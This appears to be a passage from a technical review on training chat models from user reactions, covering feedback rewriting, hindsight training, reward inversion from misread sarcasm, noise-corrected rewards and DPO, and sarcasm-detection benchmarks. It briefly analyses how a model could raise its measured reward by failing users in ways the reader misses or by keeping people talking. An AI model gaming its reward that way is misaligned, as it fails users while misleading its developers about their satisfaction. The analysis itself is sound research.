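A score of 1 or 2 doesn't record that the user wanted the table back. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept that information by turning each complaint into instructions for a better answer. GPT-4o first checked users' messages against nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It then summarised what the user wanted, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new answer following that summary. Each training pair marked the new answer as better than the original. Conversations from WildChat yielded 20,281 pairs.

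In a variant, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Smaller models often failed to follow the summary, so the researchers discarded the pairs in which the supposedly better answer didn't match it.

Training on the GPT-4o pairs raised the small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4o's writing, because Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o answers to ordinary requests, with no user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better when trained without user feedback (40.6%) than with it (39.4%).

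The signs of satisfaction include gratitude, praise and humour, and a sarcastic reply can resemble any of them. If GPT-4o classified the reply about the table as praise, the failed report wouldn't be used as a "worse" answer. GPT-4o's summary might also reverse the user's meaning by listing reports without tables as a preference. Shi and colleagues also gave such summaries to their AI judge as a checklist, so an answer that followed a reversed summary could pass the judge's test.

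If the same reply is read correctly, it is ideal material because it identifies the fault, and a rewriting model only has to put the table back. "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" contains no information about what to fix, even if the model recognises the sarcasm.

Jin and colleagues had the model do the rewriting and added a *persona*, a summary of what each user seems to prefer across all their conversations. They trained with DPO, adding the persona p to the context so that π(y|x) becomes π(y|x, p). A misreading that got into the persona could affect the model's answers to that user's later requests as well as the one about the report.

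OpenAI's o3 judged each model's answers against the original ChatGPT answers. Llama-3.1-8B won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites made using the users' complaints. A model trained on rewrites made without the complaints won 46.3%, so the users' feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. Ten people also compared answers, and the model trained with feedback beat the original Llama in 72.6% of their comparisons.

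Filtering made a much larger difference. Jin and colleagues used reward models to remove low-quality pairs, including those whose rewrite scored worse than the original. The method gained 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it. They blame the smaller gain on unhelpful prompts, harmful feedback and users who contradict their earlier requests.

The other method works even when the user hasn't complained. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's persona picks the best and the worst. On AlpacaEval 2, this method won 77.9% of comparisons, but the same procedure without personas won 77.0%, so personas added only 0.9 points to what the reward model achieved without them.

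### Learning from hindsight

Chat models can often correct themselves after a user complains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues used this ability to train a model without labels, rewrites or a reward model (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026).

Their method takes a conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. It runs the same model over the same answer twice, first normally and then with o added to the prompt as "a future user message". For each word or part of a word yᵢ in the answer, it computes

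Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) ]

where y₍<i₎ is the part of the answer before that word. If the word becomes less likely once the model knows how the user will react, A is negative and training makes the word less probable. If it becomes more likely, training reinforces it. On average this is equivalent to minimising

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₍<i₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍<i₎) ), summed over the words of the answer

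where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and training treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target. In one of their examples, a user demands a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. The extra words then receive negative values.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and it improved on every other test in the main comparison. Training on random, unfiltered WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2 score less, to 50.7, and slightly lowered maths and coding scores. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas the hindsight method raised it to 46.1.

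The model interprets the feedback itself, so an inversion would happen in the second pass. Suppose the shortened report goes straight from the introduction to the heading "Summary", where the table should have been, and the model originally gave that heading a probability of 0.6. If the model interprets the feedback as a complaint, the probability might fall to 0.15, making A log 0.25, or about −1.4. If it interprets "Brilliant" as approval, the probability might rise to 0.75, making A about +0.2.

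These numbers are invented, but the difference in size has a general cause. A probability can't exceed 1, so a word that starts at 0.6 can gain at most log(1/0.6), about 0.5, in log-probability, while its possible loss is unlimited. False praise may therefore do less damage per word here than in a swapped DPO pair, at least for words the model already favoured.

A bare "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" is harder to recognise as sarcasm. The model processes the user's message before the answer, and scores each word using only the answer up to that point. It therefore can't use the missing dates in the finished project plan to reinterpret "Brilliant". When Kleine Buening and colleagues tried messages unrelated to the answer, the values stayed near zero and were occasionally weakly positive. The model might treat uninformative sarcasm the same way, but those examples don't show whether it does.

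#### Splitting the message first

One message may contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request, and hindsight training applies all of them at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, break each message into parts and compare each part with the original task. Their system, SLIFT, imagines the set of all answers that would fully satisfy the request, and sorts a part according to how much of that set meets it:

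- *Fix*: every valid answer would have this property, as with a corrected fact.
- *Spec*: only some valid answers would have it, as with an analogy from the kitchen.
- *Null*: the part is irrelevant, ambiguous or in conflict with the task, or asks for something else.

Two small add-ons to the same frozen model then learn different things. The Generalist learns the Fix parts by a version of the hindsight method, so that they become default behaviour. Its loss for each word is

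KL(p_G ‖ p_H) + λ × KL(p_G ‖ p_B)

Here p_G denotes the Generalist's probabilities, p_H those of the original model when the Fix parts are in its input, and p_B those of the original model without any feedback. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the Generalist from changing more than the corrections require. The Specialist takes each finished answer and either leaves it unchanged or applies a Spec refinement. Null parts provide no training signal.

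Splitting a message into parts could help with sarcasm. "Brilliant" doesn't ask for any particular property and should become Null, while "you deleted the one table I needed" should become a Fix. The model could only misread the sarcasm as praise during the split, for instance by extracting "the user is glad the table is gone". A purely sarcastic "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" should also become Null, which loses the example but does no harm.

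SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average on MemoryBench, a test of learning from past feedback, from 49.2 to 55.9, while the ordinary hindsight method reached 49.6. When Li and colleagues hid the original task from the step that sorts the parts, the average for a second model, Ministral3-14B, fell from 53.2 to 50.7. However, MemoryBench uses simulated users, and an AI annotator judged that 97% of tasks in their logs came with relevant, specific and usable feedback, compared with 50% in logs from real people. SLIFT's gain on held-out requests from the real logs was modest.

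### What users do next

A user who repeats a request probably didn't get what they wanted, whatever their tone. Voice assistants have learned from such repetition for years. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes a system for Amazon's Alexa that models successive requests as a Markov chain, in which each wording leads to the next with some probability. Each path ends in success or failure, which the system infers from users' feedback.

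Suppose many people say "turn on bed lamp", fail, then say "turn on bedroom lamp" and succeed. The chain shows that the second wording tends to succeed, so Alexa can silently substitute it the next time somebody uses the first. The system changes the request without changing how Alexa answers.

Once a system starts making substitutions, they shape the feedback it learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), from Amazon, reports that ignoring this effect leads to wrong and missed substitutions over time. The proposed system tracks how each substitution performs, and it cut defects by up to 31% relative to the older approach.

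*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying a similar idea to whole conversations with chat models. The method classifies a user's next message as either a "refinement", which tries to repair the previous answer and counts as negative, or a "follow-up", which moves on and counts as positive. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, then makes answers that lead to refinements less likely. The paper is a published technical disclosure, so it isn't evidence that any product works this way.

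The reply about the table fits neither class neatly because it complains about the answer but doesn't ask for anything. A reader that looks for a repair request might label it a follow-up, which would reward deleting the table. If the user also writes "Put the table back", the right label is obvious. For Alexa, the weak point is deciding whether a path ended in success. If a lamp stays off and the user says "Oh, great job" and then walks to the switch, there is no second request to learn from.

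### Does the feedback help?

Correctly reading a complaint is only worthwhile if training on it improves the model, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had given negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, with or without the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. For comparison, they also trained with KTO, which uses only whether each original answer received positive or negative feedback.

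The table shows their results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, while the requests in WildBench are longer and more detailed. GPT-4 graded the responses on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
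| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to failed requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to failed requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaint and left Vicuna below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely.

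Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. In their 2026 experiments on real conversations, both a large and a small model fixed more faulty answers when given the user's complaint. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the two revisions side by side, it more often chose the one made without the complaint.

That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed it and the other hadn't. The judge picked the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In a cleaner test with planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. The judge tended to miss the same faults that a similar model couldn't find without help, and it favored improvements in style.

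The small model fixed more of the planted errors when it received more detailed feedback: 49% unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Even a vague sarcastic complaint like "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" is therefore useful if the reader understands it correctly, but a complaint that names the missing table is more useful.

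The 34% figure is less reliable than the others because the automatic check for fixed answers agreed only weakly with a human on real conversations. The figures for planted errors are more reliable, and in those tests a judge still did barely better than chance on the large model's revisions.

Other results support the idea that judges undervalue users' feedback. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons on LMSYS conversations, answers written with the complaint beat answers written from scratch 19% of the time when the judge wasn't shown the complaint and 48% when it was. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o often preferred answers that didn't reflect the user's wishes until it was given a checklist of them. These results also cast some doubt on Jin and colleagues' filter. It removes rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, so it may discard good corrections that the reward model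 scores too low.

Still, biased judging doesn't fully explain the drop on WildBench. The same judge gave the feedback-trained models better marks on MT-Bench, so the bias would have to be much stronger on harder questions. That is plausible, since judges miss more when a problem is hard, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a fall from 51.7 to 31.8. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised answers one at a time, without training a model. Their experiments are good evidence that complaints help a model repair an individual answer, but Liu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that training on thousands of such repairs makes a better model.

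In a small trial, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that human annotators also struggled with the side-by-side comparison. The answers were long, the differences were small, and the topics often required expertise the annotators didn't have.

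## What does a misread reaction do to the reward?

Misread reactions can shrink the reward gap between better and worse answers, or reverse it. If misreadings are equally common for every answer, better answers still earn more reward on average, but by a smaller margin. If misreadings are more common for the worse answer, that answer can earn the higher reward (*reward inversion*), and training then favours it.

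### When the error rates are the same for every answer

Suppose a share p of the users who react to an answer are satisfied with it. The reader gives +1 for a reaction it takes as positive and −1 for one it takes as negative. Two numbers describe its mistakes: the false accept rate a is the share of dissatisfied users it takes as satisfied, and the false reject rate b is the share of satisfied users it takes as dissatisfied. (If the reader abstains, the reaction drops out of all these shares.)

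A satisfied user produces +1 with probability 1 − b and −1 with probability b, which averages 1 − 2b. A dissatisfied user produces +1 with probability a and −1 with probability 1 − a, which averages 2a − 1. The expected measured reward is therefore

R = p(1 − 2b) + (1 − p)(2a − 1)

A perfect reader would give 2p − 1. To find how much the measured reward rises with satisfaction, take the slope of R in p:

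(1 − 2b) − (2a − 1) = 2(1 − a − b)

Suppose a satisfied user counts as +1 and a dissatisfied user as −1, and the system misreads a fraction a of dissatisfied reactions and a fraction b of satisfied ones. These errors multiply every difference in average reward between answers by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, answers that satisfy 80% and 60% of users have measured rewards of 0.56 and 0.32, while their true rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, but the better answer still has the higher reward.

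The order reverses only if a + b is greater than 1. A reader that ignores the reaction and labels at random has a + b equal to 1, so a reader with uniform errors inverts the reward only if it does worse than chance. The detectors that Saito and colleagues tried on ChatGPT users' messages did moderately better than chance, so their a + b is below 1, but not by much.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the threshold on Python problems, where running the code shows whether an answer works. They flipped the results at random, at rates they chose, and used them to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO. In this common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

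| False accept rate (a) | False reject rate (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The model improved whenever a + b was below 1, barely changed at 1, and lost nearly all its ability just above it. Rad and colleagues had predicted this from an equation for the share w of wrong answers during training:

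dw/dt = −η × (1 − a − b)/s × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and s is the spread of the measured rewards. Everything except 1 − a − b is positive, so the sign of that term determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. The equation also implies that a noisy reader only slows learning, and that with enough training the model would reach the same result as with an accurate reader.

In practice, a model trained on misread reactions may never perform as well as one trained on correctly read ones. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original version, so training maximises reward minus β × KL, where KL measures how far the model has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. If misreadings multiply reward differences by 0.6, the penalty has the same effect as one 1.67 times as strong would if every reaction were read correctly. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues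 (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, under a fixed penalty, noisy rewards leave a GRPO-trained model with a strictly lower success rate, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

Uniform errors can also do damage if the model can influence how many reactions it gets. The measured reward can be rewritten as

R = (1 − a − b)(2p − 1) + (a − b)

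The last term cancels when training compares two answers to one request, but not when the system adds up rewards over a whole conversation. In that case, if a is larger than b, every extra reaction adds a small bonus unrelated to quality, so training rewards the model for keeping people talking. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models reward errors with a table of error probabilities and makes the general point that such errors can change which behaviour is optimal.

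### When the errors depend on the answer

Error rates probably differ between answers. An answer with an obvious fault may get blunt complaints, while a warm, apologetic one may get thanks even from users it didn't help. Suppose the reader never misreads a satisfied user, so b = 0, and 100 users react to each of two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60 | 50 |
| False accept rate | 0.05 | 0.4 |
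| Dissatisfied users taken as satisfied | 2 | 20 |
| Reactions taken as negative | 38 | 30 |
| True reward | 0.20 | 0 |
| Measured reward | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Answer B satisfies fewer people but scores higher. Its a + b is only 0.4, so the reader is better than chance on both answers, yet it still ranks them in the wrong order.

The measured reward is always 1 minus twice the share of reactions that the reader takes as negative. Training on it therefore reduces *recognised* complaints, and a model can do that by satisfying more people or by failing them in ways that the reader misses. With b = 0, the worse answer B wins if

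(1 − p_B)(1 − a_B) < (1 − p_A)(1 − a_A)

In the example, this happens once B's false accept rate passes 24%. When two answers are closer in quality, a smaller difference in error rates can reverse their order.

False rejects can also make a better answer score lower than a worse one. If a fifth of A's satisfied users express their approval as friendly insults and the reader classifies these as disapproval, A's measured reward is −0.04, even with no false accepts. An answer that satisfies half its users, with no misreadings, would score higher, with a reward of 0.

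In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature, such as one involving the word "python". When it did so every time, some models stopped improving early and others collapsed. When it did so only half the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The formula predicts this for problems with a right answer, where a correct solution has p = 1 and a wrong one has p = 0. A wrong solution can then match a correct one's average reward only if the checker accepts it every time. Users' verdicts are rarely so one-sided, so a system that interprets their reactions has much less room for error.

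A small number of wrong labels can matter a lot if they all concern one kind of answer. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the refusal can then be labelled as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues found and fixed about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of their data. When they trained their 4-billion-parameter reward model without the fix, its accuracy on test items where refusing was right was 28.5%, compared with 90.4% with the fix. The unfixed version did better on items where the chatbot should have helped, 97.0% to 72.0%, because it had come to favour almost any answer over a refusal. The users in these cases were dissatisfied, but the labels were wrong about the answers. Labels that were wrong because someone had misread the users would have the same effect on training.

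Inversion can also get worse as training goes on. If training makes B more common, the reader receives more of the reactions it is worst at reading, and its overall false accept rate climbs from near 0.05 towards 0.4. A developer who measured the reader's accuracy only before training would miss this rise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic checkers, warns of this kind of drift, although its evidence for some kinds of checker is thin. It also finds that random errors mostly delay learning, while false accepts that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

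### When praise is rare

Some methods train only on answers that users seemed to like. For these methods, the share of apparent praise that is false matters more than the false accept rate, and the two can differ widely.

In the WildChat proportions, there are 17 dissatisfied users for every sincere praise, so the false share is

17a / (1 + 17a)

If 2% of the dissatisfied users word their reaction as praise and the reader takes the praise as sincere, 34 of every 134 praises are false (25%). At 5%, 85 of every 185 are (46%). Both rates are assumptions. Either could describe a rare habit that the reader never detects or a common one that it usually detects. For example, if 10% of dissatisfied users were sarcastic or falsely polite and the reader detected four in five, the remaining 2% would be misread as praise.

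To keep the false share below 10%, the false accept rate has to stay under about 0.7%. Ordinary accuracy scores would hide the problem, because a reader that makes no other mistakes still labels 98% of the 1,800 satisfied and dissatisfied users correctly in the 2% case and 95% in the 5% case.

Misread reactions do much less harm to a method that learns from both complaints and praise than to one that only imitates praised answers. If the errors are uniform, a false accept rate of 5% shrinks the reward differences between answers by 5%, which hardly changes training for the first method. At the same rate, nearly half the examples the second method imitates are failures. Kongsilp found that the share of failed attempts in his shopping assistant's training examples correlated closely with its final performance.

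Scarcity may also explain a result from Rad and colleagues. Two of their settings had the same value of 1 − a − b (0.3), but the model did slightly worse with false accepts (14.6%) than with false rejects (16.0%). The model solved only about one problem in eight at the start, so with a false accept rate of 0.7, about five in six of the programs the checker accepted would have been wrong. With a false reject rate of 0.7, the checker accepted very few programs, but all of them worked.

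### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a and b, they can undo the errors on average. The trick is to replace +1 and −1 with two other numbers, x for a positive reading and y for a negative one, chosen so that a satisfied user is worth 1 on average and a dissatisfied user −1:

(1 − b)x + by = 1

ax + (1 − a)y = −1

The solution is

x = (1 − a + b) / (1 − a − b)

y = −(1 + a − b) / (1 − a − b)

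With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a positive reading becomes 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and a negative one becomes −1.2/0.6, or −2. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1 for a satisfied user and 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1 for a dissatisfied one. Negative readings get more weight because this reader rarely mistakes a satisfied user for a dissatisfied one, so a negative reading is better evidence than a positive one.

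Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) worked out this kind of correction for classifiers that sort examples into two classes, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assumed that labels flip at random, at a known rate for each class, and that the two rates sum to less than 1. On one artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels wrong.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) applied the correction to rewards. One of their tests was CartPole, a simple game in which the player earns +1 for every step that a pole stays upright, up to 200. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise rate of 0.7, the average reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so dropping the pole as soon as possible maximizes the noisy reward. A standard learning method scored 57 with the noisy rewards and 178 with corrected ones.

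The system also estimated the error rates. It collected many noisy rewards for the same action in the same situation, took the majority as the truth, and counted how often the rest disagreed. At an error rate of 30%, correcting the rewards with these estimates raised the average score on five Atari games by 81%, although the score on one game, Seaquest, fell from 409 to 262.

### Where the correction fails

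As a + b approaches 1, the corrected rewards become very large. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, a positive reading counts as 9 and a negative one as −11, although the actual verdicts are worth 1 and −1. The corrected rewards are still right on average, but a few misreadings can outweigh the rest of the data. Wang, Liu and Li show that the amount of data needed can grow with 1/(1 − a − b)². Compared with a reader that makes no mistakes, the reader with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 could need about 2.8 times as much data, and this one 100 times as much. At a + b = 1, the readings contain no information about the verdicts, and the correction would divide by zero.

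Small mistakes in the estimated error rates, a and b, matter more when 1 − a − b is close to zero. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of existing reward models on about 1,500 maths answers, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. By their calculation, a sample of that size estimates 1 − a − b to within about 0.11. That is accurate enough if the true value is 0.6, but if it is 0.2, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31, and the correction could multiply the rewards by anywhere from about 3 to 11.

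Developers would find it harder to measure a and b for users' reactions than for maths answers, because they can't plant a typical sarcastic reply the way they can plant a maths error. They would need the users' own verdicts. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes having to know the error rates as the bottleneck in using such methods. The majority vote doesn't solve this problem, because most answers in a chat log have only one reaction, and if the reader takes "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" literally every time, its readings all agree and the estimated error rate is zero.

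The most serious failure occurs when the rates vary with the answer. Suppose developers test the reader on equal numbers of reactions to answers A and B from the table. Of every 90 dissatisfied users, it misreads 22, so they estimate a single false accept rate of 0.24 and correct both answers with it:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0 |
| Measured reward | 0.24 | 0.40 |
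| Corrected with one rate for both | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Corrected with each answer's own rate | 0.20 | 0 |

Correcting every answer with the single rate makes things worse. It stretches and shifts all the rewards in the same way, so B stays ahead and its false lead grows from 0.16 to 0.21. Correcting each answer with its own rate would work perfectly, but developers would need to know how users react to that kind of answer when it fails. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a general form of the correction in which the error rates can differ between examples, but it doesn't make those rates any easier to find.

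Differences between users cause a similar problem. Suppose 80% of users mean what they write, with a = 0.05 and b = 0, and the rest constantly joke and tease, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. If both groups are equally satisfied, the overall rates are 0.2 and 0.08, which make the reader look accurate. For the jokers, though, a + b is 1.2, so their rewards are reversed. A model that can tell the groups apart, from their requests or from a stored summary of each user, could improve for most people while getting steadily worse for the jokers.

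Even with the right error rates, the correction can have no effect under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread, which cancels any correction that stretches and shifts all the rewards equally. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the spread would have been without errors. In their tests with two real reward models, this raised accuracy on maths problems by just under 3 percentage points. The simple correction works unchanged in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread, and in their tests of that variant the gains ranged from about 2 to 7 points.

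With one reward model, GRPO reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the simple correction, and 79.1% with the adjusted one. According to the paper's algebra, the simple correction should have changed nothing. The drop of nearly 4 points suggests that results vary by about that much between training runs, which is a reason for caution about the smaller gains.

### Correcting preference pairs

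Many methods train on preference pairs instead of rewards, and there a misreading can swap the two answers. Suppose a system pairs an answer that satisfied its user with one that didn't, and uses the pair only if the reader labels one positive and the other negative. The pair comes out in the wrong order only if the reader misreads both users, so the share of swapped pairs is

ε = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

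With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that is about 4.5%. It exceeds one half exactly when a + b exceeds 1, which is the same threshold as before.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted the correction to DPO. If L is the ordinary DPO loss, their version is

L_robust = [ (1 − ε) × L(pair as labelled) − ε × L(pair swapped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.4, this is 3 times the loss for the pair as labelled minus 2 times the loss for the swapped pair. Over many pairs, 60% in the right order and 40% swapped, the extra terms cancel and leave the loss from clean data. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident in every label but doesn't remove the bias.

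To compare ordinary, conservative and robust DPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after swapping the preferred and rejected reviews in a random 40% of them. A separate sentiment model scored the results from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. In theory, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would with clean data, where ε is the fraction swapped, or 25 times as many at this noise level. The test was also easy, because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

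The robust loss needs a value for ε, and estimates of noise in preference data disagree widely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite a range of 20–40% and propose a loss that tolerates a bad guess. With Δ for the quantity that DPO puts inside σ, and c = ε/(1 − ε), it is

L = −log [ (exp(Δ) + c) / (exp(Δ) + 1) ]

The new loss provably gives the right solution as long as the assumed share of swapped pairs, ε, is at least as high as the true share, so developers can guess high. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, and these often include swapped pairs. The new loss nearly ignores such pairs and concentrates on those where the model scores the two responses about equally.

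A loss that ignores pairs contradicting what the model has learned works if the errors are scattered. But if a reader usually takes sarcastic praise literally when it is about plans without dates, most of the pairs about such plans have the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The model then learns the wrong preference, and the loss ignores the few correct pairs because they contradict it.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most robust methods assume uniform error rates, while real preference data has more errors on complex or ambiguous requests. It calls learning from such data an open challenge, and estimates the noise in two public datasets at 6.1% and 1.4%, far below the 20–40% range. Assuming a uniform rate can be worse than not correcting for noise at all. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which errors tied to particular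 features badly hurt a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no explicit noise handling often did better.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair of answers. A second model, trained alongside the language model, uses features of the pair to predict whether its label is wrong. This is closer to what sarcasm requires, but the features have to include evidence of the sarcasm. For "Brilliant, exactly what I needed", that evidence is the missing dates, and an estimator that uses only how confident or fluent the two answers are would probably miss it.

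## How accurately do machines detect sarcasm?

Language models released in 2026 still misread many indirect remarks that people understand. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on teasing, sarcastic and otherwise indirect comments from Chinese social media. The models chose the right interpretation 69% of the time on average, compared with 91% for people. Most published tests set detectors the easier task of deciding whether a message is sarcastic. On English test sets that are half sarcasm, the better detectors have been right about 70–83% of the time, though those scores come mostly from models of 2023 to 2025. Sarcasm is rare in most real conversation, so even a detector with 83% accuracy would flag far more sincere messages than sarcastic ones.

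### What the scores measure

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven large language models on six collections of English messages. The counts below are for 299 tweets from one collection and are calculated from the published percentages. Both models shown saw two labelled examples with each tweet.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic tweets flagged | 34 of 38 | 3 of 38 |
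| Other tweets flagged | 58 of 261 | 11 of 261 |
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Precision | 37.0% | 21.4% |
| Recall | 89.5% | 7.9% |
| F1 | 52.3% | 11.5% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all messages that the detector gets right. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of sarcastic messages that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are sarcastic. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either of them is low:

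F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama 3 has the higher accuracy here even though it missed 35 of the 38 sarcastic tweets. A detector that flagged nothing would have an even higher accuracy, 87%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure unless the two classes are about the same size. Some researchers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sarcastic messages and the F1 for the rest. Guessing on a balanced set gives a macro-F1 of about 50%.

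If a developer used a sarcasm detector to check users' praise, each sarcastic remark it missed would become a false accept. Each sincere remark it flagged as sarcastic would be discarded or, if the system reversed the label, become a false reject.

### Tests of 2026 models

Hong and colleagues built 4,735 multiple-choice questions, each with a comment, the discussion before it and five possible interpretations. Language models wrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them. Each model's score excluded the questions it had written. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, scored highest at 81%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.7.

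A small model probably doesn't understand indirect remarks that much better than GPT-5.5. The scores depended heavily on which model wrote the question. GPT-5.5 got 95% of Claude's questions right and 31% of Llama 4 Maverick's, so some of the errors may come from badly framed questions. Bad framing can't explain the whole gap, though, because people correctly answered 91% of a random sample of 300 questions.

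Without the earlier discussion, the models' average score fell from 69% to 30% (guessing would score 20%). Removing only the original post lowered three of the models' scores by about 6–7 percentage points each, so the replies must have contained some of the same clues.

Many of the mistakes probably wouldn't change whether a reaction was classified as positive or negative, since the models often detected the irony but misjudged its target or how serious it was. A more worrying mistake, which Hong and colleagues describe as common, is interpreting an unpleasant remark as a kinder one. For example, when a commenter mocked a news story about a person with Down syndrome becoming a lawyer, DeepSeek V4 Pro interpreted the comment as admiration. A model that makes this kind of mistake would interpret sarcastic complaints as praise.

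The other recent test covers satire, which ridicules real people or events, often through irony. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues took single sentences from Romanian news sites, both satirical and factual, and replaced some words with English, German, French or Italian ones to imitate bilingual writing. On 391 sentences that people had checked, GPT-5 reached a macro-F1 of 61.1%. Three newer models did no better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.1%, GPT-6 Astra 58.3% and GPT-6 Sol 55.0%.

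These sentences provide little context because they appear without the rest of the article, and tags replace the names of people and places. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 61.8% as released and 72.6% after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on labelled examples. Part of the difficulty was therefore learning what the annotators counted as satire, which a general-purpose model cannot determine in advance.

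### Who decides what is sarcastic?

Detectors learn from labelled messages, and researchers have obtained the labels in several ways.

| Collection | Messages | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | 51,189 tweets | Writers' hashtags, such as #sarcasm |
| SARC | 533 million Reddit comments | Writers' "/s" markers |
| iSarcasmEval | Tweets | Writers, who labelled their own tweets |
| Riloff; SemEval 2018 | Tweets | Hashtags, then outside annotators |
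| MUStARD | 690 sitcom scenes | Outside annotators |

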